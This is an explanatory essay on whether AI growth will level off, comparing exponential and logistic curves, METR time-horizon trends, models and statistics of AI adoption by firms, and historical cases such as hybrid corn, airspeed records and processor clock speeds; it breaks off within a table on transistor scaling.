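# Whether AI growth will level off: S-curves, saturation and public resistance

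## What it means for AI growth to level off

Since about 2019 the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have grown so fast that researchers often call the growth exponential, meaning that it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. The best-known chart of this growth comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled human's work, that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon of the leading systems doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the horizon had by then reached about one human work week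 and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that pace continued for two more years, the horizon would reach about two years of human work.

Sceptics often respond to such charts by saying that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, or sigmoid, which rises faster and faster until it reaches its steepest point, then slows towards a limit. They are right. In an epidemic, each patient infects a few others, and cases multiply until few people are left who have not had the virus. New infections then slow, and the total number of cases levels off. AI cannot grow exponentially forever either, because it depends on chips, electricity and money.

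The slogan that growth must eventually level off is no help in predicting when it will do so, or at what height. It is as true on the third day of an epidemic as on the hundredth. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines a chart of AI ability with a line marked "High". The curve may well flatten below that line, but the fact that it must flatten somewhere is no reason to expect this. Forecasters who try to predict from the data when growth will slow have a poor record, and they now disagree about AI. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, fits an S-curve to METR's data and places the steepest growth in the past. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps to an exponential, on the grounds that the data show no slowing.

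### Exponential growth and the logistic curve

Write y for the level of whatever is growing and y′ for its rate of change per year. Exponential growth means that y′ is a fixed proportion of the level:

y′ = k·y

The constant k is the proportional growth rate, and y doubles every ln(2)/k, or about 0.69/k. If the doubling time is seven months, k is about 1.2 per year and y grows 3.3-fold each year. If it is 3.6 months, k is about 2.3 per year and y grows tenfold each year.

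The standard S-curve is the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published in 1838 as a model of a population with limited resources. Its equation has one more factor:

y′ = k·y·(1 − y/L)

L is the ceiling that the curve approaches, and k is now the early growth rate, while y is far below L. The factor in brackets is the share of the ceiling still unfilled. When y is 1% of L, the bracket equals 0.99 and the equation is almost the same as the exponential one. As y rises, the proportional growth rate falls in a straight line, to half of k when y is half of L and to zero when y equals L. With k = 1 per year, the logistic curve and an exponential from the same starting point compare as follows.

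| Years | Logistic curve, share of ceiling | Its growth rate per year | Exponential, share of the same ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 2.4 | 10% | 90% | 11% |
| 4.6 | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 6.8 | 90% | 10% | 891% |
| 9.2 | 99% | 1% | 9,801% |

For more than two years, the exponential and logistic curves are so close that ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. When the logistic curve reaches half its maximum, the exponential is twice as high, and the gap widens rapidly after that.

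The halfway mark is also the inflection point, where an S-curve stops speeding up and starts slowing down. The yearly gain, k·y·(1 − y/L), is largest at y = L/2, where its derivative with respect to y, k·(1 − 2y/L), equals zero. Percentage growth falls from the start, so someone who tracks it can notice a slowdown while the absolute gains are still getting bigger every year.

A logistic process takes ln(81)/k to grow from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, L, or about 4.4 years when the rate constant k is 1 per year. This is because the ratio of the level reached, y, to the growth remaining, L − y, grows exponentially at rate k throughout. The ratio is 1/9 at 10% of the ceiling and 9 at 90%, an 81-fold increase.

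L cancels out of that formula, so a curve with a high ceiling takes no longer to get through its bend than one with a low ceiling, though it bends later and at a higher level. If the time horizon is now one work week and k is 2.3 per year, a ceiling of ten work weeks puts the inflection point about eleven months ahead. A ceiling of 1,000 work weeks, or some twenty years of one person's work, puts it three years ahead. Today's growth rates in the two cases would differ by only about a tenth. Growth levels off in both cases, but AI never completes more than a few months of human work at a stretch under the lower ceiling, while under the higher one it can eventually take on tasks that would fill half a person's career.

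### Four quantities under one name

"AI growth" can refer to growth in capability, in the resources that go into AI, in adoption or in economic output. Each follows its own curve and may have its own ceiling, and much of the disagreement about levelling off arises because people are talking about different kinds of growth.

Capability is what AI systems can do. The week-long time horizon is a current example, with the caveat that the underlying tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. (METR also uses a logistic curve to calculate each model's horizon, but that curve runs from likely success on short tasks down to likely failure on long ones. It describes a single model, and has no bearing on whether progress over the years is S-shaped.)

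Capability has no natural unit, so the shape of its growth depends partly on how it is measured. A time horizon measured in hours can keep doubling, but a test with a maximum score of 100% has to flatten near the top even if the models keep improving. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* takes the scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, as evidence of a slowing S-curve, but also raises the possibility that this ceiling effect caused the flattening. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Linear growth on the index can correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared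 four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three.

Resources are the inputs to AI: the computing power ("compute") that trains and runs models, and the electricity and capital behind it. Anthropic, for example, filed a prospectus in the autumn of 2026 to sell shares to the public, and a company can spend the proceeds of such a sale on chips and data centres. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cites a statement from that prospectus about the pace of AI progress. Growth in resources is easy to confuse with growth in capability because it helps cause it, but either can continue without the other. Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are improvements in method that get more out of the same chips. Under that description, capability can keep rising for a while without new chips.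 It can also stall during a building boom if methods stop improving and each extra chip adds less than the last.

Adoption is the number of people and organisations that use AI, and how much of their work they give to it. OpenAI's own employees, a small group of adopters, now give the company's models real tasks from their jobs. Adoption is the only one of the four quantities with a ceiling known in advance, at least when measured as a share of a population. No more than 100% of firms or adults can use a product, but there is no obvious limit to how intensively they use it.

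Economic output is the value of the goods and services that an economy produces, usually measured as gross domestic product (GDP). AI adds to output only to the extent that people use it to produce more or better things. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI multiplies their own labour about twelvefold, but labour is only one input to production. By Cotra's rough calculation, researchers' labour must increase about tenfold to double the pace of capability progress, because researchers also need compute for their experiments and because good ideas get harder to find. Output likewise rises by less than the speedup in any business where AI speeds up one step and the other steps stay as slow as before.

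In older technologies, capability and adoption have levelled off at different times. The speed record for jet aircraft has stood at about 3,500 km/h for decades, while the number of passengers has multiplied. In rich countries, nearly everybody had a mobile phone long before the phones stopped getting better. In AI, test results and performance at real work may be diverging in a similar way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that forecasters extrapolate from METR's chart with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The data cover only two companies and a few months, and real work is harder to score than a test. Still, the comparison is a reason not to infer AI's value at work from its results on tasks with checkable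 answers.

### The loop that joins them

The four quantities also reinforce one another. Better models bring in more revenue, either from new paying users or from existing users who pay more. AI companies spend that revenue, along with money from investors who expect more of it, on compute to train better models. A shorter loop runs inside the companies, where models write code and run experiments for the researchers who build the next models. This loop already seems to matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put recent capability progress at Anthropic at about twice its earlier pace, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

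A loop of this kind produces exponential growth, described by y′ = k·y, only if a given percentage gain in capability always leads to the same percentage gain in the next period. If each gain leads to a smaller one, growth slows and the curve bends into an S. The bracket in the logistic equation represents this slowing. If each gain leads to a larger one, growth is faster than exponential for as long as that lasts.

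Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the shorter loop into three stages: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort yields more capable models. A weakness at any stage weakens the whole loop. Each stage can be checked separately, which is useful because evidence for one is not evidence for the next. For example, models may do a great deal of research work without a proportional rise in total progress if the researchers are all waiting to use the same chips.

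### Saturation and backlash

Growth can slow because of saturation or backlash. Saturation is slowing that comes from the process itself, because few potential adopters are left, the technology has reached a physical limit, or further effort brings smaller and smaller gains. Backlash is organised opposition by the public, workers, consumers or governments that restricts a technology or raises its cost. Both can produce the same flat line on a chart, but they differ in what would restart growth. A new invention can get round a technical limit, while an election can bring in a government that lifts a ban.

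In the logistic equation, saturation means that the bracket shrinks as y approaches a fixed ceiling, L, whereas backlash changes the constants. Slow permits for data centres reduce k, and a law that keeps AI out of schools reduces L for adoption. Opponents may even push L below the level already reached, in which case the bracket turns negative and y falls. Saturation alone never makes y fall, since a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling flattens without coming down. So when a technology declines, the cause is something other than saturation, such as a rival product, a lost market or organised opposition.

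Saturation could begin at any step in the longer loop. Better models may stop bringing in more revenue, either because companies run out of new customers or because last year's model already does all that customers need. Each dollar of revenue may buy less compute if power stations and chip factories cannot keep up. Additional compute may also improve models less and less. In the shorter loop, the most likely bottleneck is compute for experiments. Davidson argues that research at Anthropic has already doubled in pace without hitting this limit, which rules out the strongest version of the worry, but that the limit could still slow research later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's report as finding no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns so far, though this evidence covers only the progress Anthropic has already made.

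Backlash can act on the same links from outside. Boycotts, strikes and laws against particular uses reduce revenue. A moratorium, or legal pause, on building data centres stops companies from turning money into compute, however much money they have, and limits on automated AI research would directly restrict the shorter loop. Backlash is not always easy to distinguish from saturation. A data centre without a grid connection may be waiting for transformers or for a county board that residents have lobbied, and quite possibly for both. Mowshowitz also mentions that the companies could choose to stop. A company that slows down out of its own caution fits neither definition, but a slowdown prompted by legislators threatening to act counts as backlash.

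## Why adoption follows an S-curve, and how far AI adoption has gone

Adoption is the field with the longest record of S-curves. Since the 1940s researchers have plotted the spread of seeds, machines, drugs and household appliances, and in most cases the share of users followed an S-curve. Researchers have never agreed on why. Sociologists and marketing scholars mostly hold that people copy one another. Many economists think the curve can arise without copying, because a falling price makes the technology worth buying for one group after the next. Engineers have tended to picture a new technology taking over the market of an old one. All of these processes produce nearly the same curve, so a good fit to the data isn't evidence for any one of them over the others. But each explanation implies a different cause for the ceiling, and so different ways to raise or lower it.

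### Copying other people

The American sociologist Everett Rogers gave the imitation account its standard form in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). People may hear of a new product from the media, but most wait for the opinion of somebody they know who already has it. Rogers called the first 2.5% of adopters innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters, the next 34% the early majority, the next 34% the late majority, and the last 16% laggards. These percentages are a convention, since Rogers got them by cutting a bell curve at its mean and at whole standard deviations.

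In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, put the idea into an equation. Let L be the size of the market, meaning everyone who will ever adopt, and y the number who have adopted so far:

y′ = (p + q·y/L)·(L − y)

The first bracket is the chance per year that a person who has yet to adopt will do so, and the second is the number of such people. Part of that chance, p, is constant and represents advertising and other outside influences. Bass called it the coefficient of innovation. The rest grows in proportion to the share of the market that already has the product, at a rate set by q, the coefficient of imitation. The equation becomes the logistic curve, with k equal to q, when p is zero. If q is zero, adoption doesn't follow an S-curve, because sales start at their highest and fall as fewer potential buyers remain.

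Typical values for past products are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. With these values, adoption begins at 3% of the market per year, all of it from outside influence. The adoption rate peaks after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, or about 6.2, at 11% of the market per year, with imitation accounting for about 85% of new adopters. By then (q − p)/(2q) of the market, about 46%, has adopted the product. After ten years, 81% has.

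Bass fitted the equation to sales of eleven household goods, including refrigerators and clothes dryers, and it matched them well. But L, the size of the market, is a fixed number in this model, so the equation doesn't explain why a market is the size it is or how that size would change if the price halved.

### Different buyers, falling prices

Economists have an alternative explanation called the threshold model. A technology is worth more to some buyers than to others, and each buyer adopts it when the benefit exceeds the cost. It is also called the probit model, after the statistical method economists use to estimate it.

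Suppose that a software tool is worth $1,000 a year to the median firm. Suppose also that its value across firms follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. The share of firms that buy depends on the price:

| Price per year | Firms that buy |
|---|---|
| $4,000 | 2% |
| $2,000 | 16% |
| $1,000 | 50% |
| $500 | 84% |
| $250 | 98% |

If the price halves every two years, adoption follows an S-curve for eight years, even though firms ignore one another. If the price sticks at $500, adoption stops at 84%. In this model, the remaining 16% are sensible not to adopt, because the tool is worth less to them than it costs, though Rogers would have called them laggards.

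Paul David's 1966 study of the mechanical reaper is the classic application. David calculated that in the early 1850s a farm in the American Midwest needed about 46 acres of grain before a reaper paid for itself. A few years later, harvest labour had become more expensive relative to the machine and about 35 acres were enough, so a reaper was worth buying on many more farms. Alan Olmstead later objected that neighbours often shared or hired reapers, so a small farm could use one without buying it. The objection also applies to software, because a threshold that assumes each firm bears the whole cost is too high if firms can rent.

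### Taking over an old market

John Fisher and Robert Pry, of the company General Electric, proposed a still simpler model in 1971. Let f be the new technology's share of a market and 1 − f the share that the old one keeps. Their claim was that the ratio of the two grows exponentially:

f/(1 − f) = e^(k·(t − t₀))

Here t₀ is the date at which the new technology reaches half the market. This is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. The ratio forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and Fisher and Pry drew such lines for seventeen substitutions, including margarine for butter and detergent for soap. They concluded that a substitution that reaches a few per cent of the market will go to completion. Their list is a weak basis for that rule because it consists of substitutions that were succeeding, so it gives little evidence of how many others stall at 20%.

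The model suits uses of AI that replace something, such as machine translation of documents that a person used to translate. It is less useful where AI does work that nobody did before, because there is no old market whose size would set the limit.

### Hybrid corn and the moving ceiling

Hybrid corn is the best-studied case of an S-curve whose start, speed and ceiling all have an explanation. Breeders cross inbred lines of corn to get seed that yields some 15 to 20% more than ordinary varieties, and American farmers took it up from the early 1930s. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a separate logistic curve to the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed in each of 31 states. The curves fitted closely, and they differed a great deal:

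| State | Reached 10% of its ceiling | Early growth rate, k | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling, share of corn acreage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Wisconsin | 1936 | 0.69 | 6.4 | 91% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 94% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 53% |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 8.6 | 80% |

Profit largely explained all three differences. The start date depended on the seed producers. Seed bred for Iowa was of little use in Alabama, so somebody had to develop hybrids for each region, and companies went first where cornfields were densest and selling was cheapest. Southern farmers could hardly have adopted early, because good hybrids for the South did not exist until the mid-1940s.

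The speed of adoption depended largely on how much farmers would gain by switching. A 20% increase in yield adds more bushels to an acre that already yields well, and earns more money on a farm with many acres of corn. The yield before hybrids and the corn acreage per farm together accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in speed between states, and for much of the variation in ceilings. Where the average profit from switching was high, no farmer stood to lose by it, but in marginal areas some did. Others there grew only enough corn for the household, a cow and a few chickens, and had no use for more.

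Rural sociologists had attributed slow adoption to farmers' own circumstances, such as education and living standards. When Griliches added an index of living standards to the calculation, it made no clear difference. This result does not quite rule out the sociologists' explanation, because poor farmers and poor corn land went together so closely that the data could barely separate their effects, as Griliches (1960) conceded in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*.

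The ceilings were the least certain part of the work. Griliches found them by trial and error, replotting each state's data with different ceilings until the points fell on a straight line. In 1960 Griliches warned that the ceiling "is not unique or constant" and would change with better hybrids or a better market for corn. By then the South was already heading for 70 to 80%, well above the ceiling fitted to Louisiana. In 1980 Robert Dixon, using later data, found that hybrids had taken over nearly all the acreage even in the states with low estimated ceilings. Griliches later named the rising yield and falling price of hybrids as major drivers of their spread.

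The ceiling on adoption is the share of possible users for whom the technology is economically worthwhile at its current quality and price. A better or cheaper AI model raises that share, while a tax, a licensing rule or a legal risk lowers it, even among people who have no objection to the technology.

### The lag between countries

The same reasoning applies between countries, over much longer periods. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated when 15 technologies reached each of 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag was shorter for newer technologies. They also estimated that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

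In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that the lag had shrunk from more than a century for steamships to under ten years for the internet. Poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how early they got new technologies, but they had been falling further behind in how intensively people used them.

AI fits this pattern. A chatbot reaches any country with an internet connection on the day of its release, unless its maker or a government blocks it, so the arrival lag is close to zero. But the intensity of use varies between countries. Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks use of the company's Claude models, showed in September 2025 that a country with 1% more income per person had about 0.7% more use per person.

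### How many people and firms use AI

Individuals were the first to adopt generative AI. By July 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, or roughly one adult in ten worldwide, according to *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI staff and outside economists. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in a national survey that nearly 40% of US adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the same survey series put use at work at about 41% in November 2025.

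Official figures from autumn 2026 show that AI use by firms is rising in Germany, Finland and Latvia. In Germany, 37% of firms with at least ten employees use AI, up from 26% a year earlier (Destatis, *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). Finland's share rose 17 percentage points to 55% (Statistics Finland, *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026*, 2026), and Latvia's rose 6.3 points to 18.5% (Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana*, 2026).

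The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about any business function, and the share jumped to between 17 and 18%. By early October 2026 it had reached 24.6%, according to the series reproduced in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

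The bureau then changed the question again because of an executive order, and now asks businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, wondered whether the new name would distort the answers. The first two results with the new name were 24.2% and 25.0%, so any effect looks small.

We can work out how fast each country is moving along its curve from two readings about a year apart. The calculation below uses the ratio of users to non-users, as Fisher and Pry did, and assumes a ceiling of 100%.

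| Country | Earlier share of firms | Share in 2026 | Early growth rate, k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 12.2% | 18.5% | 0.49 |
| United States | 17.3% | 24.6% | 0.50 |
| Germany | 26% | 37% | 0.51 |
| Finland | 38% | 55% | 0.69 |

The levels of adoption are not comparable, because the American survey includes the smallest employers, but AI is spreading at similar rates. It is spreading through American, German and Latvian firms about as fast as hybrid corn spread through Alabama, and through Finnish firms about as fast as the corn spread through Wisconsin. These rates assume a ceiling of 100%, and if the ceiling is lower, the true rates are higher. At their present pace, Latvian firms would take about three and a half years to reach Finland's level.

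None of these series shows a levelling off. The American share rose by 2.5 points between mid-November 2025 and mid-April 2026, and by 4.8 points over the next five and a half months. On a logistic curve, yearly gains grow only until the halfway mark, so at face value the ceiling is at least about twice the present level. In September 2025 Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, published a chart of Census data from the same survey in which AI use at companies with 250 or more employees had slipped from about 14% to 12%. Willison redid the chart and found that the share had reached 40.7% by October 2026, though on the broader question, so the earlier dip was either noise or a pause.

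One supplier's curve can flatten while total adoption keeps rising, so a single company's sales can wrongly suggest that the market is full. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes an index from Ramp, a company that handles business payments. The share of Ramp's customers that pay OpenAI has been level since late 2025, while the share that pay Anthropic climbed steeply in 2026 and is now larger.

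Ramp's figure for all AI suppliers is 55.9%, more than twice the Census Bureau's. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, attributes such gaps to different populations and questions. Ramp records payments by its own customers, who are not a cross-section of American business, and it misses free tools. Company size also matters, because the 18% of American firms that used AI in the winter of 2025–26 employed 32% of the workforce covered (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, the figure was 69% (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026, *Firm Data on AI*).

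### From trying AI to reorganising work

A firm counts as an adopter in all these percentages whether one employee uses a chatbot or the whole company runs on AI. Griliches's curves instead measured the share of acreage planted with hybrid seed. Almost no farmer planted the whole farm with it in the first year of trying it, so the share of farmers who had planted any would have been much higher than the share of acreage. The comparable measure for AI would be the share of work that people do with it, which is much smaller than the share of firms that use it.

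How often people use AI gives some idea of the gap. In the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, 23% of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week, but only 9% used it every working day. ChatGPT's 700 million users in mid-2025 sent about 18 billion messages a week, fewer than four a day each, and most were unrelated to work. More than two-thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, for an average of one and a half hours a week, or about 4% of a forty-hour week.

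Even fewer firms have reorganised their work around AI. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the American firms that use AI use it in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds use it only to help people with tasks they already do. Of the firms that have handed tasks over to AI entirely, 71% have done so for a small number of tasks. Only about one business in ten answered this survey, so the exact figures are uncertain, but European results are similar. In the EU, 42% of small and medium-sized companies use AI or automated management tools, mostly in a limited and experimental way, and only 2% let them make decisions without a person (The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026)).

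The use of AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task on their own, is a better sign that a company is changing how it works. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a survey of managers for the consultancy McKinsey. Among those at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was extending agents across the business, up from 27% a year before. At smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%.

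### Do organisations set the pace?

Slow reorganisation is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They separate four steps that people lump together as "AI progress": researchers invent methods, companies build them into products, individuals and firms start to use the products, and society reorganises itself around them. Only the first step moves as fast as benchmark scores. The later steps depend on people who must learn from experience, and on organisations and laws that change slowly. They conclude that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, whatever happens in the laboratories.

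Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on two examples. In the first, hospitals bought a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system had done well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. They argue that such experiences force users to go slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In the second, factories gained little when they merely replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor. The larger gains came when owners rebuilt the factory floor around many small motors and retrained the workers, which took about forty years.

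Bick, Blandin and Deming found that generative AI reached more people within two years than the personal computer did within three. Narayanan and Kapoor had addressed this evidence of fast adoption in their essay, where they argued that a computer cost thousands of dollars while a chatbot is free to try, and that people spent few hours using generative AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they added that a company can put a product in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that this is deployment, and diffusion depends on what people then do with the product. As evidence, they reported that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users were using its more capable reasoning models on a given day, many months after release, although it took only a click.

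The 2026 figures mostly support their view of how fast ordinary businesses adopt AI. If the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months between November 2025 and October 2026, it grew about eightfold, while the share of American firms using AI rose by seven percentage points. Weak models are probably not what holds back the other three-quarters of firms, since last year's models could already draft a letter.

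Organisations may not be the bottleneck. Griliches's farmers also looked slow to change until somebody calculated what they stood to gain. On a threshold view, a firm without AI may have judged correctly that the present tools would not justify the effort of learning them. Better tools would then change its decision, so capability would set the pace of adoption by making AI more profitable. The pattern by firm size supports this view. Large organisations have the most procedures and committees to slow them down, yet they are adopting AI fastest in Latvia, Finland and the United States. A large firm can spread the fixed cost of learning over more work, much as a large farm could with hybrid seed. Both accounts are probably partly right, since the cost of reorganising is one of the costs a firm weighs.

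A more serious limit on the argument is that AI can become more capable without being widely adopted. Models help to build better models inside a handful of companies, whose staff are among the heaviest users of AI. Slow adoption elsewhere would reduce these companies' revenue, but it would not directly stop this work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. In a November 2025 article written jointly with people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, they agreed that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it were built and deployed soon.

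Their timescale of decades should also be split into the time firms take to start using AI and the time they take to reorganise around it. At a rate of 0.5 a year, adoption goes from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in about nine years, so most firms that have any use for AI should be using it by the mid-2030s. The time to reorganise is harder to estimate, because no statistical office has yet published a long series on it. Firms' own plans are some guide to adoption in the near term. In 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's report on a US government study. By late 2025 their forecasts were about right. In the spring of 2026, between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months (U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026)), and by the autumn the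 actual share had passed 23%.

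## When past technologies stopped improving

An adoption curve shows how many people use a technology, whereas a performance S-curve shows how well it works, by a measure such as an aircraft's speed or a lamp's light per watt. Richard Foster, a McKinsey consultant, popularised performance S-curves in a 1986 book. In his account, a technology improves slowly while researchers learn what works, quickly while they exploit what they have learned, and slowly again as it nears a physical limit. Light bulbs hardly improved during the twentieth century, even as they spread to nearly every home in the rich world. Sood, James and colleagues (2012) estimated in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* that incandescent lamps became about 12% more efficient with each improvement, and that improvements came 20 years apart on average.

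Foster plotted performance against research effort, while most charts today plot it against time. If effort keeps growing, performance can rise steadily over time even as each unit of effort achieves less. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Performance can also stop rising because researchers have moved to another field, even if more work on the old technology would still improve it.

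The curve's shape therefore depends partly on companies' choices. *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) compares two electric-car companies that relied on lithium-ion batteries. Better Place rushed to market with existing batteries, which drivers would swap at stations instead of recharging. It sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013. Tesla began with an expensive sports car and spent years developing better batteries before it sold a mass-market model. Gans and colleagues conclude that strategy limits long-run performance more than physics does. Their example supports a narrower claim, that one company can get stuck below the physical limit. Lithium-ion technology kept improving despite Better Place's failure, with battery costs falling 90% between 2010 and 2018.

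### How a series of S-curves can make an exponential

When one technology levels off, another may take over. Suppose each generation of a technology follows a logistic curve with an early growth rate of 1 per year. A new generation reaches its halfway point every ten years, and its ceiling is ten times as high as the previous generation's. The best performance available at any date then rises tenfold per decade, or 26% a year on average, for as long as new generations keep coming.

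The record rises unevenly. For nearly five years in each decade it gains less than 5% in total, because the old generation is close to its ceiling and the new one is still worse. An analyst who fitted an S-curve in those years could estimate the old generation's ceiling exactly and still forecast the record incorrectly.

More generally, if each generation multiplies the ceiling by r and arrives T years after the last, the long-run growth rate is ln(r)/T. This rate doesn't depend on the early growth rate k, only on how often inventors produce a new generation and how much higher its ceiling is. Exponential growth therefore ends when there is no successor.

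An older technology can retake the lead after a newer one passes it. Sood and colleagues found that flat LCD monitors first beat the older cathode-ray monitors on resolution in 1996, but cathode-ray monitors then regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001. Sony kept investing in cathode-ray monitors and eventually had to make LCD monitors in a joint venture with Samsung.

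### Airspeed

The official airspeed record rose from 41 km/h in 1906 to 755 km/h in 1939, all with piston engines and propellers. Propellers then ran into the speed of sound, about 340 metres per second at sea level. The tip of a propeller blade moves forward with the aircraft and also round in a circle, so its speed through the air is

tip speed = √(forward speed² + rotation speed²)

When an aircraft flies at 750 km/h, or 208 metres per second, and its blade tips rotate at 270 metres per second, the two motions combine to bring the tips to the speed of sound. In wind-tunnel tests of two-blade propellers for NACA, the predecessor of NASA, Stack, Draley and colleagues found serious losses of efficiency linked to tip speed. An early paper, *Air Reactions to Objects Moving at Rates Above the Velocity of Sound*, had correctly disputed engineers' belief that this limit was an absolute barrier,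 but the limit still ended the rapid progress. The piston-engine speed record is now 855 km/h, only 13% above the 1939 record.

Jets, which have no propeller, took the speed record in 1945 but soon met a different problem. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the compression of air has little effect on drag up to about 70 or 80% of the speed of sound, but beyond that shock waves form and drag climbs. In 1946 the Swallow, a British experimental jet, broke up in the air. Time's *Supersonic Nemesis* reported that some airmen feared the Swallow's unofficial speed of 650 mph (1,046 km/h) might be close to the permanent record for anything resembling an aeroplane. The official record passed 650 mph within a year, and in 1956 another British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, reached 1,132 mph.

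Progress then sped up. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* calculates that the airspeed record grew by an average of 16 mph a year before the Fairey Delta 2, and by 129 mph a year from then until 1965. AI Impacts (2019) found that growth in the land speed record rose from 1.8 to 164 mph a year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars. In both cases, the record's past growth did not predict its growth under the new technology.

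The current airspeed record, 3,530 km/h, dates from July 1976, when two US Air Force officers flew an SR-71 Blackbird reconnaissance jet over a measured course in California. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the end of the trend to the limits of ramjets, which compress air by their own forward motion, and to a lack of economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. The lack of will was probably more important. Rhodes (2011) reports in *Absolute Blackbirds* that the Air Force had looked for records it could break on "a typical training sortie", so the flight was hardly an all-out attempt. Several pilots flew the Blackbird faster on other occasions, and a crewed rocket plane, the X-15, had reached 7,274 km/h in 1967.

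Demand had changed. Rhodes quotes the record pilot, Al Joersz, as saying that the industry's emphasis then shifted from speed and altitude to manoeuvrability and stealth. Satellites took over much of the Blackbird's reconnaissance work, and by the late 1980s its operating costs were under scrutiny, as 19FortyFive recounts.

### Processors

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it performs each second. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 740,000 steps per second (0.74 MHz) in 1971, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion (3.8 GHz) in late 2004. Clock speed had doubled every 2.7 years for 33 years. At the same pace, it would have passed 600 GHz by 2024, but the fastest desktop chips that year reached about 6 GHz.

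The reason lies in how transistors use power. Engineers make chips faster by shrinking their transistors. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that this doesn't make the chip hotter if the voltage and every dimension shrink by the same factor, s. A transistor's power use is proportional to C·V²·f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. The table shows how each quantity changes.

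| Multiplied by | If voltage shrinks too | If voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance, C | 1/s | 1/s |
| Voltage, V | 1/s | 1 |
| Clock speed, f | s | s |
| Power per transistor | 1/s² | 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | s² | s² |
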